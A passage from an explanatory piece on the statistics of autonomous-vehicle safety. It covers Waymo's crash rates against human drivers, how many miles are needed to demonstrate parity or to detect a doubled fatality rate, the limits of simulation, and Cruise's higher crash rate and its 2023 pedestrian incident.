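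| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes another driver hits the robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo car was hit from behind and two in which it hit the car ahead. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles in general, the automated vehicle hit the other about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one driver in each role.

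This ratio alone can't show that automated vehicles are good at avoiding the car ahead, because it would also be low if they braked abruptly and other drivers often ran into them. Crash rates per mile help separate the two explanations. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain, and the true change could even be a slight increase, but there is no sign of an increase large enough to explain the ratio.

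In the IIHS study, 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened while its car was stopped. A guarantee that covers only collisions while the robot is moving would not have ruled out any of them.

These figures measure a whole vehicle system rather than a deep RL policy alone, including its sensors, software, speed limits, restricted routes and the human staff who advise the car remotely in unusual situations. Waymo's cars, for example, are designed to obey the speed limit, which may prevent many serious injuries regardless of how well the cars avoid obstacles. Waymo also combines many software versions in one total.

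Simulation can put a controller in the same situations as a human driver. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. However, the test included only situations in which people had crashed, so it couldn't reveal any in which the human would have done better. A set of scenarios selected because one controller fails has the same limitation.

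### How much driving reveals a shortfall

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. NHTSA estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. By the same calculation as for collision-free runs, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher by driving this far without a death:

$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.10\times10^{-8}}\approx 272\text{ million miles}.$$

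One death would raise the requirement to 431 million miles. Roads are getting safer, which also raises the requirement. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for January to March 2026 at 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 303 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost match the distance in the first calculation. But Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its cars also drive on city streets, whereas the national rate includes freeways and country roads. And the national rate divides total deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts as one death for two cars' driving. A robotaxi company would count that death in full against its own car. Teoh and colleagues avoid both problems by counting vehicles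 in fatal crashes in Waymo's areas. They found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in such crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Showing parity with this rate would take only 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

A safer fleet can easily fail such a test. A fleet with half the national death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer, it would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles, in a test that allowed up to 12 deaths.

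Showing that a controller is *worse* than human drivers requires a different calculation. The last column of the table gives the distance a test must cover to have an 80% chance of detecting a crash rate twice the human rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The first three human rates come from Waymo and the last from Teoh and colleagues.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one to show parity | Miles to detect a doubled rate |
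|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 43 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 410 million |

These figures fit Waymo's judgement in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Waymo also noted that severe collisions are much rarer.

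Each type of crash must be assessed separately, over enough miles to measure its rate, because a low total can hide a serious weakness. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, 19% more than expected at the human rate. The uncertainty interval ran from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many, so the data could not rule out a serious problem with cyclists, even though total crashes were clearly down. Waymo's later figures, from more than five times the mileage, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

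A large difference in minor crashes can appear much sooner. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human drivers, including Uber drivers. Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, had driven only about 750,000 miles without a driver, but its crash rate was already significantly above the human benchmark. Strict reporting rules may explain part of the gap, but Waymo also reported its crashes under federal rules, and its rate was below the benchmark.

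That mileage was far too low to reveal anything about severe crashes. At the human rate in the table, Cruise's cars would have had about a 15% chance of at least one crash with a serious injury. Cruise's most notorious failure came to light in 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A test that continued after the first impact might have revealed this problem beforehand, which comparing crash rates could not have done.
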